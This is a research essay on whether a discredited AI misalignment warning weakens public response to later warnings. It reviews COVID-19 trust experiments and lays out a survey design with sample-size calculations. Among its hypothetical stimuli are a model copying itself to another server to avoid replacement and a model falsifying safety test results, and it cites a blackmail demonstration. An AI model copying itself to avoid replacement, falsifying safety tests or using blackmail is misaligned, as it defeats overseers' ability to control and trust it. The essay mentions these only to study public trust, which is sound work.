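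A vague warning about unreliable sources may reduce trust in accurate information more than a false claim does. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,196 people, in which misinformation replaced one of the top results on a page of search results about Covid-19. People distrusted the false result but trusted the accurate ones below it as much as before. When the researchers added a banner saying that the sources might be unreliable, trust in accurate results fell. By analogy, one bad AI warning might not reduce public trust in good ones, but hearing that such warnings are generally hype might. None of these studies can confirm this, because none showed people a second AI warning after a rebuttal or a charge of hype.

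## Do people discount later warnings after an earlier one proved wrong?

Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that they do. When researchers reminded people that officials had changed their position, people trusted the officials less and gave less weight to a new official forecast. In the studies that allow a calculation, trust and perceived expertise fell by 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is at least as large as the increase in concern from most AI warnings. But in almost all of these experiments, the earlier message had understated the danger. A cry-wolf effect follows a false alarm, and no published survey experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a new warning after one.

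### A death toll worse than projected

In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments on trust in COVID-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. The third tested how people respond when new findings force a major reversal, according to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*. Reading about a reversal lowered trust in science, Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*.

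In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, participants read that the death toll was worse than scientists had first projected. This differs from a cry-wolf effect, in which the earlier warning overstates the danger.

Real projections were changing in the same direction at the time. The University of Washington model, which the White House cited most, first projected 90,000 American deaths. The modellers cut this to 60,000 in April, then raised it in May to 134,475 by early August, as Dyer reported in *Covid-19*. The country had passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. The May projection had a 95% range of 95,092 to 242,890, so even its lower end was above both earlier figures. The cut from 90,000 to 60,000 was a small example of a warning being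 scaled back, but Kreps and Kriner did not test how people respond to downward revisions.

They also had some participants read dramatic accounts of worst-case outcomes, in the style of an *Atlantic* article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". These accounts raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science, according to *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell press release. Kriner told Dolan that such messages can rally support at first but may do harm in the long run, when new data contradict them.

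That cry-wolf prediction may be right, but the experiments don't establish it. One experiment found the gain from alarming language and another found the loss from a reversal, and the reversal made the pandemic look worse. Someone who had read a worst-case account and then learned that deaths were higher than projected might have thought the account was right. To test the prediction, Kreps and Kriner would have had to show people an alarming projection, tell them it was much too high, and then ask what they thought of the next one.

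The other experiments varied who criticised the models. A quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, lowered support for using models to guide reopening by 13% and also reduced support for science in general. Republican criticism had little effect, probably because people expected it. If the same is true of AI, a safety researcher who says a misalignment test was staged could do more damage than an investor who has always dismissed such tests.

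### Reminders of a president's reassurance

An experiment from April 2020 comes closer to a cry-wolf test, because it measured how people responded to a new forecast. For *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey surveyed 1,900 Americans and paid them for accuracy, to encourage them to report what they believed rather than what suited their politics. All participants saw the latest projection of coronavirus deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

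*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants read examples of President Trump playing down the virus, while others read neutral statements, such as one saying that the virus had affected American life. Everyone then read statements in which Trump acknowledged the risk. Participants who had been reminded of his earlier position revised their own estimates less in response to a CDC projection and reported lower trust in the government.

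A simple way to express how much someone relies on a forecast is:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate)

In an invented example, a woman expects 40,000 deaths, reads a forecast of 100,000 and raises her estimate to 70,000. She has moved halfway to the forecast, so its weight is 0.5. If a reminder of the president's earlier reassurance would have made her stop at 61,000, the weight would be 0.35, and the reminder would have reduced the forecast's influence by 30%. Revision is a better measure than the final estimate because two people may both end up at 70,000, one because she trusted the forecast and the other because she already expected about that many deaths.

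Rafkin and colleagues find that their results fit a simple model in which people judge how informative a government's statements are. Discounting is only one reasonable response to an earlier error. Someone who thinks the government is careless should give its forecasts less weight, while someone who thinks it habitually plays down danger should treat a high projection as a minimum and may raise their own estimate above it. But after a false alarm, carelessness and a habit of exaggerating are both reasons to discount the next warning.

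It is also unclear whether participants objected to the inconsistency or to an early reassurance that clashed with their own sense of how serious the virus was. Gretton and colleagues attribute this caveat to the original researchers and add that the effect may not extend to speakers other than Trump.

The reminders were about the president, but people discounted a projection from the CDC, a public health agency. The CDC is part of the federal government, so people closely link the two. AI companies are less closely linked to each other, though a reader who can't tell them apart might still hold one company's mistake against another.

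### Giving a range in advance

Stedtnitz and colleagues tested whether it helps forecasters to say at the start that they expect to be wrong sometimes. They ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020, when the country was starting to vaccinate.

In the first stage, participants imagined that someone offered them a COVID-19 vaccine. About half of those who received any figures learned how effective it was, and the rest learned how safe it was. Each of these halves was divided at random into three groups of about 270:

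- One group read a single figure. The vaccine was 90% effective, or 2 in 10,000 people would develop serious side effects.
- Another read the same figure with a range, which was 83% to 97% for effectiveness and 1 to 6 in 10,000 for side effects.
- The last group read the figure, the range and an explanation of why nobody could be exact, for example because the volunteers in the trials did not perfectly reflect the British population.

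The range did not reduce people's willingness to have the vaccine. The only sign of a negative effect was that people who read the range with its explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, a barely significant difference. The explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later, so they may have been reacting to this new worry rather than to the uncertainty.

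A simple comparison between groups of 270 will usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations. Stedtnitz and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they adjusted for age, trust in the health service and other traits, but they could still have missed a harmful effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Their result is good evidence against a large harmful effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

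In the second stage, participants imagined that the vaccine had been in use for a few months. They read that it had turned out to be 83% effective, or that it caused serious side effects in 6 of 10,000 people. Both results were worse than the single figure but still within the range, at its bad end.

On average, the bad news lowered willingness to have the vaccine by 0.14 points, perceived safety by 0.24 and perceived effectiveness by 0.27. Among people who had read about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were significantly more willing to have the vaccine afterwards than those who had seen only a single figure. The pattern was similar for safety but not quite significant.

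People who had seen a range were also less surprised. When the result was 83%, 84% of those shown only the single figure said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, compared with 61% of those shown the range and 57% of those who also read the explanation. For side effects, the shares who thought the vaccine was less safe than expected were 52%, 40% and 38%. Stedtnitz and colleagues conclude that ranges help because they make bad news less surprising.

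If surprise were the whole explanation, people who had seen a range should also have rated the vaccine itself more highly after the update, but in most comparisons they did not. By then everyone had read the same final figure, so everyone had about the same reason to think the vaccine was 83% effective. They may still have felt differently about the manufacturer, which had been wrong if it gave a single figure and right if it gave a range. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask about trust in the manufacturer after the update, but it fits the results better than surprise alone.

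The protection may also depend on the result falling inside the range. Someone who says the true figure is "very likely" between 83% and 97% makes a stronger claim than someone who offers a best estimate of 90%. If the vaccine had turned out to be 70% effective, the range might have made the manufacturer look worse. The University of Washington's revisions were large enough to make this a realistic worry for forecasters in a crisis.

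### When stated uncertainty has a cost

Evidence is mixed on whether admitting uncertainty weakens a message. Medical News Today reports that people in Kreps and Kriner's experiments were less likely to trust science when politicians made its uncertainty clear. Kreps says in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* that leaders can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence. Both claims could be roughly true if a cautious message persuades fewer people than an alarming one but does no worse than saying nothing.

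How badly people react to uncertainty seems to depend on its kind and on how it is expressed. In their review of earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues report that people react worst when experts disagree with each other, and often don't mind uncertainty that comes from limited data. They also describe a set of experiments by van der Bles and colleagues in which verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust in statistics and their source, while numerical ranges did not.

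Morton and colleagues found that people were less willing to take environmental action when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range instead of a single figure. But Joslyn and LeClerc found that stating the uncertainty in weather forecasts led people to take more precautions when they were needed and fewer when they were not.

People may also react in opposite ways, which an average effect would not show. In two experiments with 600 and 1,001 people, on vaccines and on extreme weather, stating uncertainty affected trust differently depending on whether the evidence agreed with what people already believed.

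Nobody can calculate a range for the risk of human extinction from AI the way a vaccine manufacturer can from the number of trial volunteers who fell ill. A range such as 1% to 50% mainly reflects disagreement among experts, which is the kind of uncertainty people react to worst. Stanford News (2019) describes research in which scientists could gain credibility by stating the uncertainty of a climate prediction, but the gain might vanish if they added that nobody could quantify the full consequences. Honest AI researchers would often have to add the same caveat.

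AI warnings also differ because they often give the probability of one event. If a forecaster says a disaster is unlikely and none happens, she got the outcome she expected, which is a stronger logical defence than any range around a vaccine's effectiveness. The public may not accept that defence, since listeners may remember only that she talked about disaster. The study by Stedtnitz and colleagues can't show whether they would accept it, because its vaccine had an effectiveness that could be measured and compared with the forecast.

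### Preparing people for a change

Officials can tell people that advice is likely to change instead of attaching a range to each claim. Gretton and colleagues began by measuring the damage from such changes. In October 2020, they gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages on masks, social distancing, transmission without symptoms and transmission by children. One version emphasised that the advice or evidence had changed, for example that officials had once advised against masks and now recommended them. The other emphasised that the advice or evidence had stayed the same.

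People who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. These effects are about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, calculated from the published standard errors. Canadians also became less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 against 3.16 on a five-point scale), while Americans did not. Vaccination intentions did not clearly change, perhaps because over 80% of participants already planned to get vaccinated.

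A second study, with 1,399 Americans, tested a remedy. Half of the participants first read a 98-word message saying that science is a process of discovery, that better evidence may emerge, and that officials who always follow the best evidence will therefore change their advice. The table shows average ratings of public health authorities (out of seven) and average vaccination intentions (out of five).

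| Outcome | No forewarning, steady advice | No forewarning, changed advice | Forewarning, steady advice | Forewarning, changed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to be vaccinated | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without forewarning, changed advice lowered ratings of the authorities' expertise by 0.39 points and of their trustworthiness by 0.37. Gretton and colleagues say that forewarning eliminated this negative effect, and it did in the sense that the two groups no longer differed.

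Forewarning raised the average expertise rating by only 0.18 points when the advice had changed and lowered it by 0.29 when the advice had stayed the same. The gap between the two therefore narrowed mainly because ratings fell for steady advice. Trustworthiness ratings rose by 0.28 points when the advice had changed and fell by 0.19 when it had not. Nearly all of the improvement in vaccination intentions came from people who had read about changes.

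A forecaster has to decide whether to forewarn people before she knows whether her advice will change. If the chance of a change is p, the expected effect on her expertise rating is:

p × 0.18 − (1 − p) × 0.29

This is positive only when p is above 0.29 / 0.47, or about 62%. For trustworthiness, the threshold is about 40%. These thresholds are rough because, with roughly 350 people in each group, each difference could easily be off by 0.2 points. Still, a message that prepares people for error has a downside if no error comes.

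Every group in Gretton and colleagues' experiment read something about the history of the advice, so the researchers can't tell how much changing the advice reduced trust and how much keeping it steady increased it. They also point out that the forewarning came from researchers. The same words might sound like an excuse from an official who was about to change her advice. People would be especially likely to suspect AI companies of making excuses, because those companies start with little public trust.

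### Admitting a mistake

Sometimes others find a warner's mistake before she can prepare people for it, and she can only decide how to respond. In five experiments published in 2025, 2,420 Americans read an invented news article about a scientist whose earlier finding had failed when an independent team repeated the study. In one version, the scientist said, "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In another, the scientist still thought the effect was real. In the third, the scientist had no comment, except in the last experiment, where nobody had asked for one.

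In the three experiments that measured trust in the scientist, participants trusted a scientist who admitted the mistake more than one who refused to or said nothing. In the first two, the scientist who admitted it also scored higher for integrity, benevolence and expertise, so the admission seems to have improved perceptions of competence as well as honesty.

Every participant in that comparison read that the finding had failed, and no group read only about the original discovery. The experiments therefore show that admitting a mistake is better than denying it, but not that it restores the trust the scientist had before. For example, if the failed study lowered trust by 1 point and the admission raised it by 0.4, trust would still be 0.6 points lower than before.

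Admitting the mistake also mostly benefited the individual scientist, and did not clearly raise trust in science, psychology or medicine as a whole. In the last experiment, with 264 people, it lowered support for public funding of science compared with the version in which nobody had contacted the scientist. That effect was small and one of many tested, so it may be due to chance. Still, an AI developer that withdraws a false alarm could plausibly improve its own reputation while making people more doubtful about AI warnings in general.

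Like someone raising a false alarm, the scientist claimed that something existed when it probably did not. But the claim had not frightened anyone or led anyone to pay for precautions. People may be less forgiving of a mistaken warning that had done either.

### Failed reassurance and failed alarm

The table shows how far each of these studies is from a test of the cry-wolf effect.

| Study | Earlier message | How it failed | New forecast or warning afterwards? |
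|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Kriner, third experiment | Projection of deaths | Too low | No |
| Rafkin and colleagues | President's reassurance | Too optimistic | Yes, a CDC projection |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues | Vaccine's effectiveness or safety | Too optimistic | No |
| Gretton and colleagues | Health advice and findings | Mostly too relaxed | No |
| Experiments on admitting a mistake | Scientific discovery | Probably false | No |

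Whether an earlier forecast was too high or too low matters a great deal for people's concern about the danger. It plausibly doesn't matter for their trust in the forecaster, because the forecast was wrong either way. Scientific American's *Leading with the Unknowns in COVID-19 Models* warns that people may trust later estimates less if early models put deaths either too high or too low.

After a false alarm, people learn that the forecaster is unreliable and that the danger may be smaller than they thought, and both lessons weaken their response to the next warning. After a false reassurance, they also learn that the forecaster is unreliable, which weakens their response, but they learn that the danger is worse than they thought, which strengthens it.

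In the earlier example, a trusted warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%. After a false alarm reduced her trust in the warner and halved her own estimate to 5%, the next warning raised it to only 21%. If a failed reassurance instead reduced her trust in the warner by the same amount but doubled her own estimate to 20%, the next warning would raise it to about 55%, higher than the 50% she would reach if the warner had made no earlier mistake. The pandemic experiments may therefore seriously understate how much a failed AI warning would reduce concern.

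On the other hand, people may forgive excessive caution more easily. Gretton and colleagues note that their own experiments and those of Rafkin and colleagues both moved from lower to higher risk, and that nobody knows whether the reverse also reduces trust. People might dislike any change in advice, or they might see strict advice that officials later relax as a sensible response to ignorance. In one earlier study that Gretton and colleagues cite, people trusted experts who urged precaution slightly more than experts who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts in that study also disagreed with each other rather than changing their minds.

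People's willingness to forgive a mistaken warning probably depends on how much they lost because of it. If they cleaned surfaces unnecessarily, they wasted some soap. An unnecessary pause in AI development could deprive people of jobs, medicines or savings, and those affected would have good reason to remember who had asked for it.

Enough warnings have failed that researchers could use real ones in survey experiments instead of inventing them, though many people will have already heard of the best-known cases. In May 2020, the *New York Times* published an internal government document that projected 3,000 American deaths a day by 1 June and a total above 200,000, according to Reason's *Lockdown Supporters Embraced Wildly Wrong COVID-19 Projections That Fit Their Preconceptions*. By 1 July, the confirmed total was a little over 125,000. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected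 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970, and the dates given in 48 of them had already passed.

The closest experiment to a failed alarm comes from early June 2020. In *How Bad Is It?*, published by the American Political Science Association, Moniz surveyed 1,600 Republicans to study how the president's words affected their view of the death toll. One group read only a headline on the number of deaths so far. Another also read the president's frequent claim that the toll would have been far higher without his actions.

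This puts a large predicted danger beside a smaller actual one, as happens when a warning proves wrong. But the claim credits the government with the difference, so readers could conclude that the worst-case projection had been right and the response had worked. Moniz studied views of the death toll, the president and social distancing, and did not give participants a second projection to believe or discount.

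## What design would test a cry-wolf effect for misalignment warnings?

To detect a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to give only some participants a second warning after the first one fails. Otherwise, they can't tell whether people responded less to the second warning or were already less concerned before it. Under plausible assumptions, detecting the effect takes about 16 times as many participants as showing that a single warning raises concern.

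### Two warnings and the news between them

Suppose participants read that a developer tested its latest model and found that it tried to copy itself to another server when its instructions mentioned a planned replacement. The developer warns that such models could become hard to control. This invented report is the first warning. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one version of what happened next:

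- An outside team repeats the test and gets the same result, which confirms the warning.
- The outside team finds that the scoring program counted routine backups as escape attempts. Once the team fixes the error, the model never copies itself, which discredits the warning.
- The outside team can't repeat the test because the developer has withdrawn the model, which leaves the warning unresolved.
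- Participants get no news and read an unrelated text instead.

Other participants read unrelated texts instead of the first warning. After a break, some participants in each condition read a new warning, from the same developer or another one, while the rest read another unrelated text. Everyone then answers the same questions. The full design has 14 groups, with three for each of the four versions above and two for people with no earlier warning.

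The new warning should describe a different kind of misbehaviour, such as a model that falsifies the results of safety tests. If it described another model copying itself, readers might reasonably suspect the same scoring error, and their doubt would reflect distrust of that one test rather than of warnings in general.

Researchers can give an invented report each of these outcomes, whereas a real report has only one, which many participants already know. But researchers have to tell participants afterwards that they made the report up, which gives everyone a false alarm about AI. They could instead ask participants to imagine the events, as Stedtnitz and colleagues did in their vaccine experiment. That experiment included a claim and news of how it turned out, but no second claim.

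Researchers could borrow many practical details from *Preregistration* (2026), the plan published in April for a megastudy of trust in climate scientists. A megastudy is a large experiment that compares many messages with the same control group. This study's organisers remove inattentive people before assigning anyone to a message, which avoids the flaw in the mock-article experiment on AI regulation.

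In the megastudy's *Questionnaire*, the control group reads about neckties, baseball or dancing. Using three texts reduces the influence of any one text's quirks. Participants say how much they trust climate scientists before reading, and afterwards rate the scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. In an AI version, participants should also estimate at the start how often developers raise false alarms, so that researchers can calculate how much those beliefs would justify discounting a warning.

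### Why some people get no second warning

The design needs groups that get no new warning because a discredited warning may lower concern before the new one arrives, for example by leading people to conclude that models are safer than they thought. If everyone got the new warning, researchers couldn't tell this earlier drop from a weaker response to the new warning. The invented averages below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how the groups without a new warning make it possible to separate the two.

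| Earlier warning | Concern without a new warning | Concern with a new warning | Response to the new warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Discredited | 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Among people who read the new warning, those with a discredited one behind them are 0.8 points less concerned. Half of that gap was there already, since their concern would have been 0.4 points lower without any new warning. The other half arises because the new warning raised their concern by 0.4 points instead of 0.8. Only this second half is a cry-wolf effect:

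cry-wolf effect = (5.8 − 5.0) − (5.0 − 4.6) = 0.4

Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. It would be zero if the new warning had raised concern from 4.6 to 5.4 among people who saw the earlier warning. They would still end up 0.4 points less concerned than those who saw no earlier warning, but the new warning would have raised their concern just as much.

The distinction matters when deciding how to respond to a false alarm. Better evidence can raise people's concern again if they merely worry less, but if they have become less responsive to evidence, each new report will affect their concern less than it would have without the false alarm.

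A separate group that doesn't see the new warning avoids two problems with asking everyone about their concern just before and just after it, though the before-and-after design might cost less. Answers can change between two surveys for reasons other than the warning, and people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

Some of the lost response could come from repetition, because a second warning may have less effect than a first even when nobody has discredited anything. Researchers can estimate this part from the people who read the first warning but got no news that it was false. Suppose they average 5.4 without the new warning and 6.0 with it, a response of 0.6. Repetition then explains 0.2 of the lost 0.4 points, and the news that the first warning was false explains the other 0.2.

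The choice of scale can also create an interaction when trust hasn't changed. In the earlier example, a trusted warning raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%. Suppose a false alarm halves her starting estimate to 5% but leaves her trust in the warner unchanged. The next warning then raises her estimate to 32%, an increase of 27 percentage points instead of 40.

For questions about probability, researchers can solve this by analysing the logarithm of the odds, which rises by the same amount in both cases. Ratings of concern have no such natural conversion, so an interaction on a 0-to-10 scale is more convincing if ratings of the warner's honesty or expertise also fall.

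### How many people the test needs

An average becomes more precise as the number of people behind it grows. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average of a group of n people has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 2.5/√n. The interaction combines four such averages, and their squared standard errors add up:

standard error = √(4 × 2.5² / n) = 5/√n

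An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all experiments would miss it. To find it 80% of the time, researchers need a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For an interaction of 0.4 points:

0.4 = 2.8 × 5/√n, so √n = 35 and n = 1,225

The four groups in the table would therefore need 4,900 people in total. Halving the interaction to 0.2 points doubles √n to 70 and so quadruples the sample, to 4,900 people in each group and 19,600 in total.

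Showing that one warning raises concern by 0.8 points takes only about 306 people, 153 in each of two groups, which is a sixteenth of 4,900. Statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this ratio. With the same total sample, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, such as the average effect of a warning. If the interaction is also half as large, the estimate has to be four times as precise, which takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

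The number of participants needed depends heavily on how much an earlier discredited warning weakens the response to a new one. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes interactions in which an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses. The table below applies these three cases to a warning that normally raises concern by 0.8 points.

| Response after a discredited warning | Lost response | People per group | Total in four groups |
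|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 0 | 0.8 | About 306 | About 1,225 |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | About 136 | About 545 |

A small experiment could therefore show that a false alarm had eliminated the public's response or turned it into a backlash. It would probably miss a weakened response, which seems more likely after one mistake.

Even 0.4 points may be optimistic. Headlines about extinction raised belief in an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.5 to 0.75 points on this scale. If a false alarm halved a response of 0.5 points, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each group to detect the interaction of 0.25. *Preregistration* notes that successful climate messages in an earlier megastudy shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 points out of 100. That is 0.1 to 0.4 points out of 10, so the whole effect of the best climate message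 was about as large as the interaction in the example.

An underpowered experiment could also mislead its readers. With 200 people in each group and the averages from the example, the response with no earlier warning would be clearly significant (p = 0.001), while the response after the discredited warning would not be (p = 0.11). Researchers might conclude that the false alarm had made people ignore the new warning. But the difference between the two responses, which is what they set out to measure, would not be significant (p = 0.26). If chance did make that difference significant, the estimate would be at least 0.69 points, 1.7 times the true size.

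Adjusting for people's initial concern reduces the sample size the test needs. If initial concern has a correlation of 0.7 with final concern, the adjustment removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in final concern. The group size needed to detect an interaction of 0.4 then falls from 1,225 to about 625. The climate megastudy adjusted only for age, gender and race, because people may skip other questions and would then drop out of the analysis. Researchers testing for an interaction would gain much more by requiring an answer to one question about initial concern.

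### Distrust of one developer or of all AI warnings

People who discount a second warning from the same developer may distrust that developer or AI warnings in general. An experiment can separate these explanations by attributing the new warning to a different developer, because that developer made no mistake.

Suppose that after the discredited warning, concern is 4.6 without a new warning, 5.0 with one from the same developer and 5.2 with one from another. The new warnings raise concern by 0.4 and 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 among people who saw no earlier warning. The discredited warning would have reduced the response to the other developer by 0.2 points and to the same developer by 0.4, with the extra 0.2 specific to the developer that made the mistake. If repetition also weakens the response, the people who saw the first warning but got no news about it show how much to subtract from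 the 0.2 and the 0.4.

Researchers should swap the developers' names at random, so that each name appears equally often on the first warning and on the second. Otherwise people might respond less to the second developer simply because they like it less. The difference between 5.0 and 5.2 then compares two groups, and detecting it takes about 2,450 people in each. The 0.2-point loss for the other developer is an interaction, so detecting it takes 4,900 people in each group.

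The loss to the other developer may be the more important result. If much of the damage from a mistaken warning falls on other companies, each company has less reason to check its warnings carefully than if it bore all the damage itself, and careful companies have reason to want common standards for publishing such tests.

The other source could also be a university group. Its warnings should remain influential if people doubt companies' motives, but not if they think nobody can test models reliably. A story about a failed scoring program gives readers more reason to doubt the tests than the motives. To study distrust of motives, researchers would need a different discrediting story, perhaps one in which the developer knew about the error and published anyway.

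### One failed warning or three

In the fable, the villagers responded to more than one false alarm before they stopped coming. An experiment with a single failed warning could find almost no effect even if people lose patience after the third.

Bayes' rule predicts different patterns depending on how well people think they know the warner. The listener in the earlier example had a short record to go on, and one false alarm cut her estimate of the danger after the next warning from 50% to 35%. Three would cut it to about 25%, so the first would lower it by 15 percentage points and the next two together by about 10. With a record ten times as long, three false alarms would cut it only to 44%, or about 2 points each.

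People might also forgive a first mistake but treat three as a pattern, in which case most of the loss would come with the second and third failures. Neither version of the example predicts this, but someone could reason this way if she suspects that a warner is either careful or hopeless and needs several failures to decide which. Comparing groups that see one and three failed warnings would show whether the damage comes mostly at first, steadily or mostly later, and so whether a developer that has already made one mistake still has much to lose.

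People who read three failed warnings have also read three times as much about AI going wrong as people who read one. Researchers should therefore compare them with people who read the same three warnings but no news of how they turned out. Each of these two histories needs one group that then reads a new warning and one that doesn't. Adding them takes four more groups, or 4,900 more people at 1,225 per group, even if the study uses only one source.

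### A break of minutes or weeks

It would be worth randomly assigning participants to wait a few minutes, a week or two months between the failed warning and the new one. If they read all the messages in one sitting, they will remember the failed warning vividly when they read the new one, and they may guess the purpose of the study. Outside a survey, months may pass between two reports of misalignment. A cry-wolf effect that disappears within a day would matter little, and in experiments by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, the effects of fact-checks and misinformation coverage on Americans were gone a week later.

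Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show that researchers can run a persuasion experiment over eight weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

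Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. This suggests that researchers should make sure people notice the warnings. If a new warning raised concern by only 0.034 standard deviations and a false alarm halved that increase, detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 people in each group. The comparison doesn't prove that spreading out a message weakens it, since the two treatments also differed in how openly the chatbot argued and probably in how recently people had encountered the argument.

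More participants also drop out when the break is long. In the climate megastudy, researchers plan for the possibility that only 60% of people return for a follow-up survey after about a week. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 28,600 people to end with 1,225 in each of the 14 groups.

The people who drop out may also differ between groups. If those most annoyed by the discredited warning don't come back, the remaining participants will look more forgiving than the public is. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning the new warning only when people return. Among returning participants with the same history of warnings, those who get the new warning will then be similar to those who don't. Participants with different histories may still differ, so researchers should also compare the groups' return rates and initial answers.

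### Many texts instead of one

If a study uses only one invented report, the details of that report may affect readers more than the news that discredits it. For example, readers might find routine backups an amusing explanation for a false alarm but react quite differently to a misread log file. Researchers could write ten first warnings, ten discrediting stories and ten new warnings, and combine them at random. This would not require more people in each group unless the texts had very different effects, and the result would apply to more than one story.

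The climate megastudy compares 20 messages with one control group. The organisers chose the messages from 105 valid proposals by 80 research teams. They include an interview with a scientist, an explanation of peer review and conversations with chatbots. The plan assigns 1,000 Americans to each message and 2,000 to the control group, which is larger because it appears in every comparison. This design has a 94% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

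Researchers could use the same method to compare ways a developer might respond to a false alarm, such as an apology, an outside audit or a promise to publish all test data. But a response can raise concern without restoring people's willingness to listen, so each one must be tested on two groups, one that sees a new warning and one that doesn't. Testing 20 responses this way would take 49,000 people, not counting the control groups, to detect an interaction of 0.4 points. Researchers could recruit fewer people by first comparing all 20 responses on how much they restore the developer's credibility, which requires no new warning, and then running the full test on the best two or three.

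The megastudy's organisers correct for many comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. If only one of the 20 messages had an effect, its p-value would usually have to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. They also name one primary outcome in advance and advise more caution about the outcomes least related to it, such as support for climate policies. In a cry-wolf experiment, the primary outcome could be how much less a new warning from the same developer raises concern.

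### Asking for money

People often say they will act and then don't, so the experiment should include a decision in which participants can give up money. Participants in the climate megastudy divide a sum of money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society, and can also sign up for a climate scientist's newsletter. In an AI version, the money could go to an independent group that tests models. Donations to the developer that gave the warning would reflect trust in that company as well as concern about AI.

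A donation may be too insensitive to serve as the main outcome. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* that none of the messages increased pro-environmental donations. If a new AI warning doesn't raise donations even among people with no earlier warning, there is no response for a false alarm to weaken, so a null result couldn't show whether a cry-wolf effect exists.

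Even if a new warning raises donations, the experiment would need a very large sample. Suppose 30% of people give something without a new warning and 34% with one, and that an earlier, discredited warning halves this increase to 2 percentage points. Detecting that 2-point reduction would take about 16,500 people in each group.

A conversation might have more effect than a text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 and then discussed it in writing with an AI or another person. Random laypeople shifted participants' views by 4.7 points, and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. The successful climate messages had effects of 1 to 4 points, but the topics differed, and a change of attitude may not lead to a donation. Researchers could deliver the new warning through a chatbot, though each participant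 would then read a slightly different warning, and some might distrust an AI that warns about AI.

### When nobody can say whether a warning failed

The main objection to this design is that misalignment warnings are rarely proved wrong as clearly as the invented one. Most have no date and no agreed test of whether they were right. A constructed demonstration, such as Anthropic's blackmail study, may be valid evidence of what a model can do even if no model ever blackmails anyone in ordinary use. The developer may also fix the behaviour because of the demonstration. One reader of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that less informed people will probably think a warner cried wolf even if the warner's advice prevented a disaster.

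In the invented story, a scoring error means the model never did what the developer reported, so the warning was false. Critics of real demonstrations more often accept the result and dispute what it means, so there is no agreed failure for an experiment to reproduce. Researchers can vary whether people are told that a warning failed, so the experiment measures the effect of telling them.

The results would still be useful because most people learn about misalignment tests from other people's accounts. The experiment could show how much a retraction or debunking article reduces the credibility of the next warning, whether other developers' warnings also lose credibility, and how long the effect lasts. The findings would apply even when the debunking is unfair, since readers who believe a false charge will act on it. The experiment can't show whether any actual warning was wrong, how often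 developers raise false alarms, or whether the public has already stopped listening.

The unresolved version is closest to what usually happens. News that nobody could repeat a test is little evidence either way, so people who read it should respond to the new warning about as strongly as those who got no news. If they respond much less strongly, they are treating a lack of confirmation as failure, and developers could lose credibility without anyone proving them wrong. Researchers should also ask participants whether they think the first warning was right, wrong or still open, because some people in every group will have reached their own verdict.

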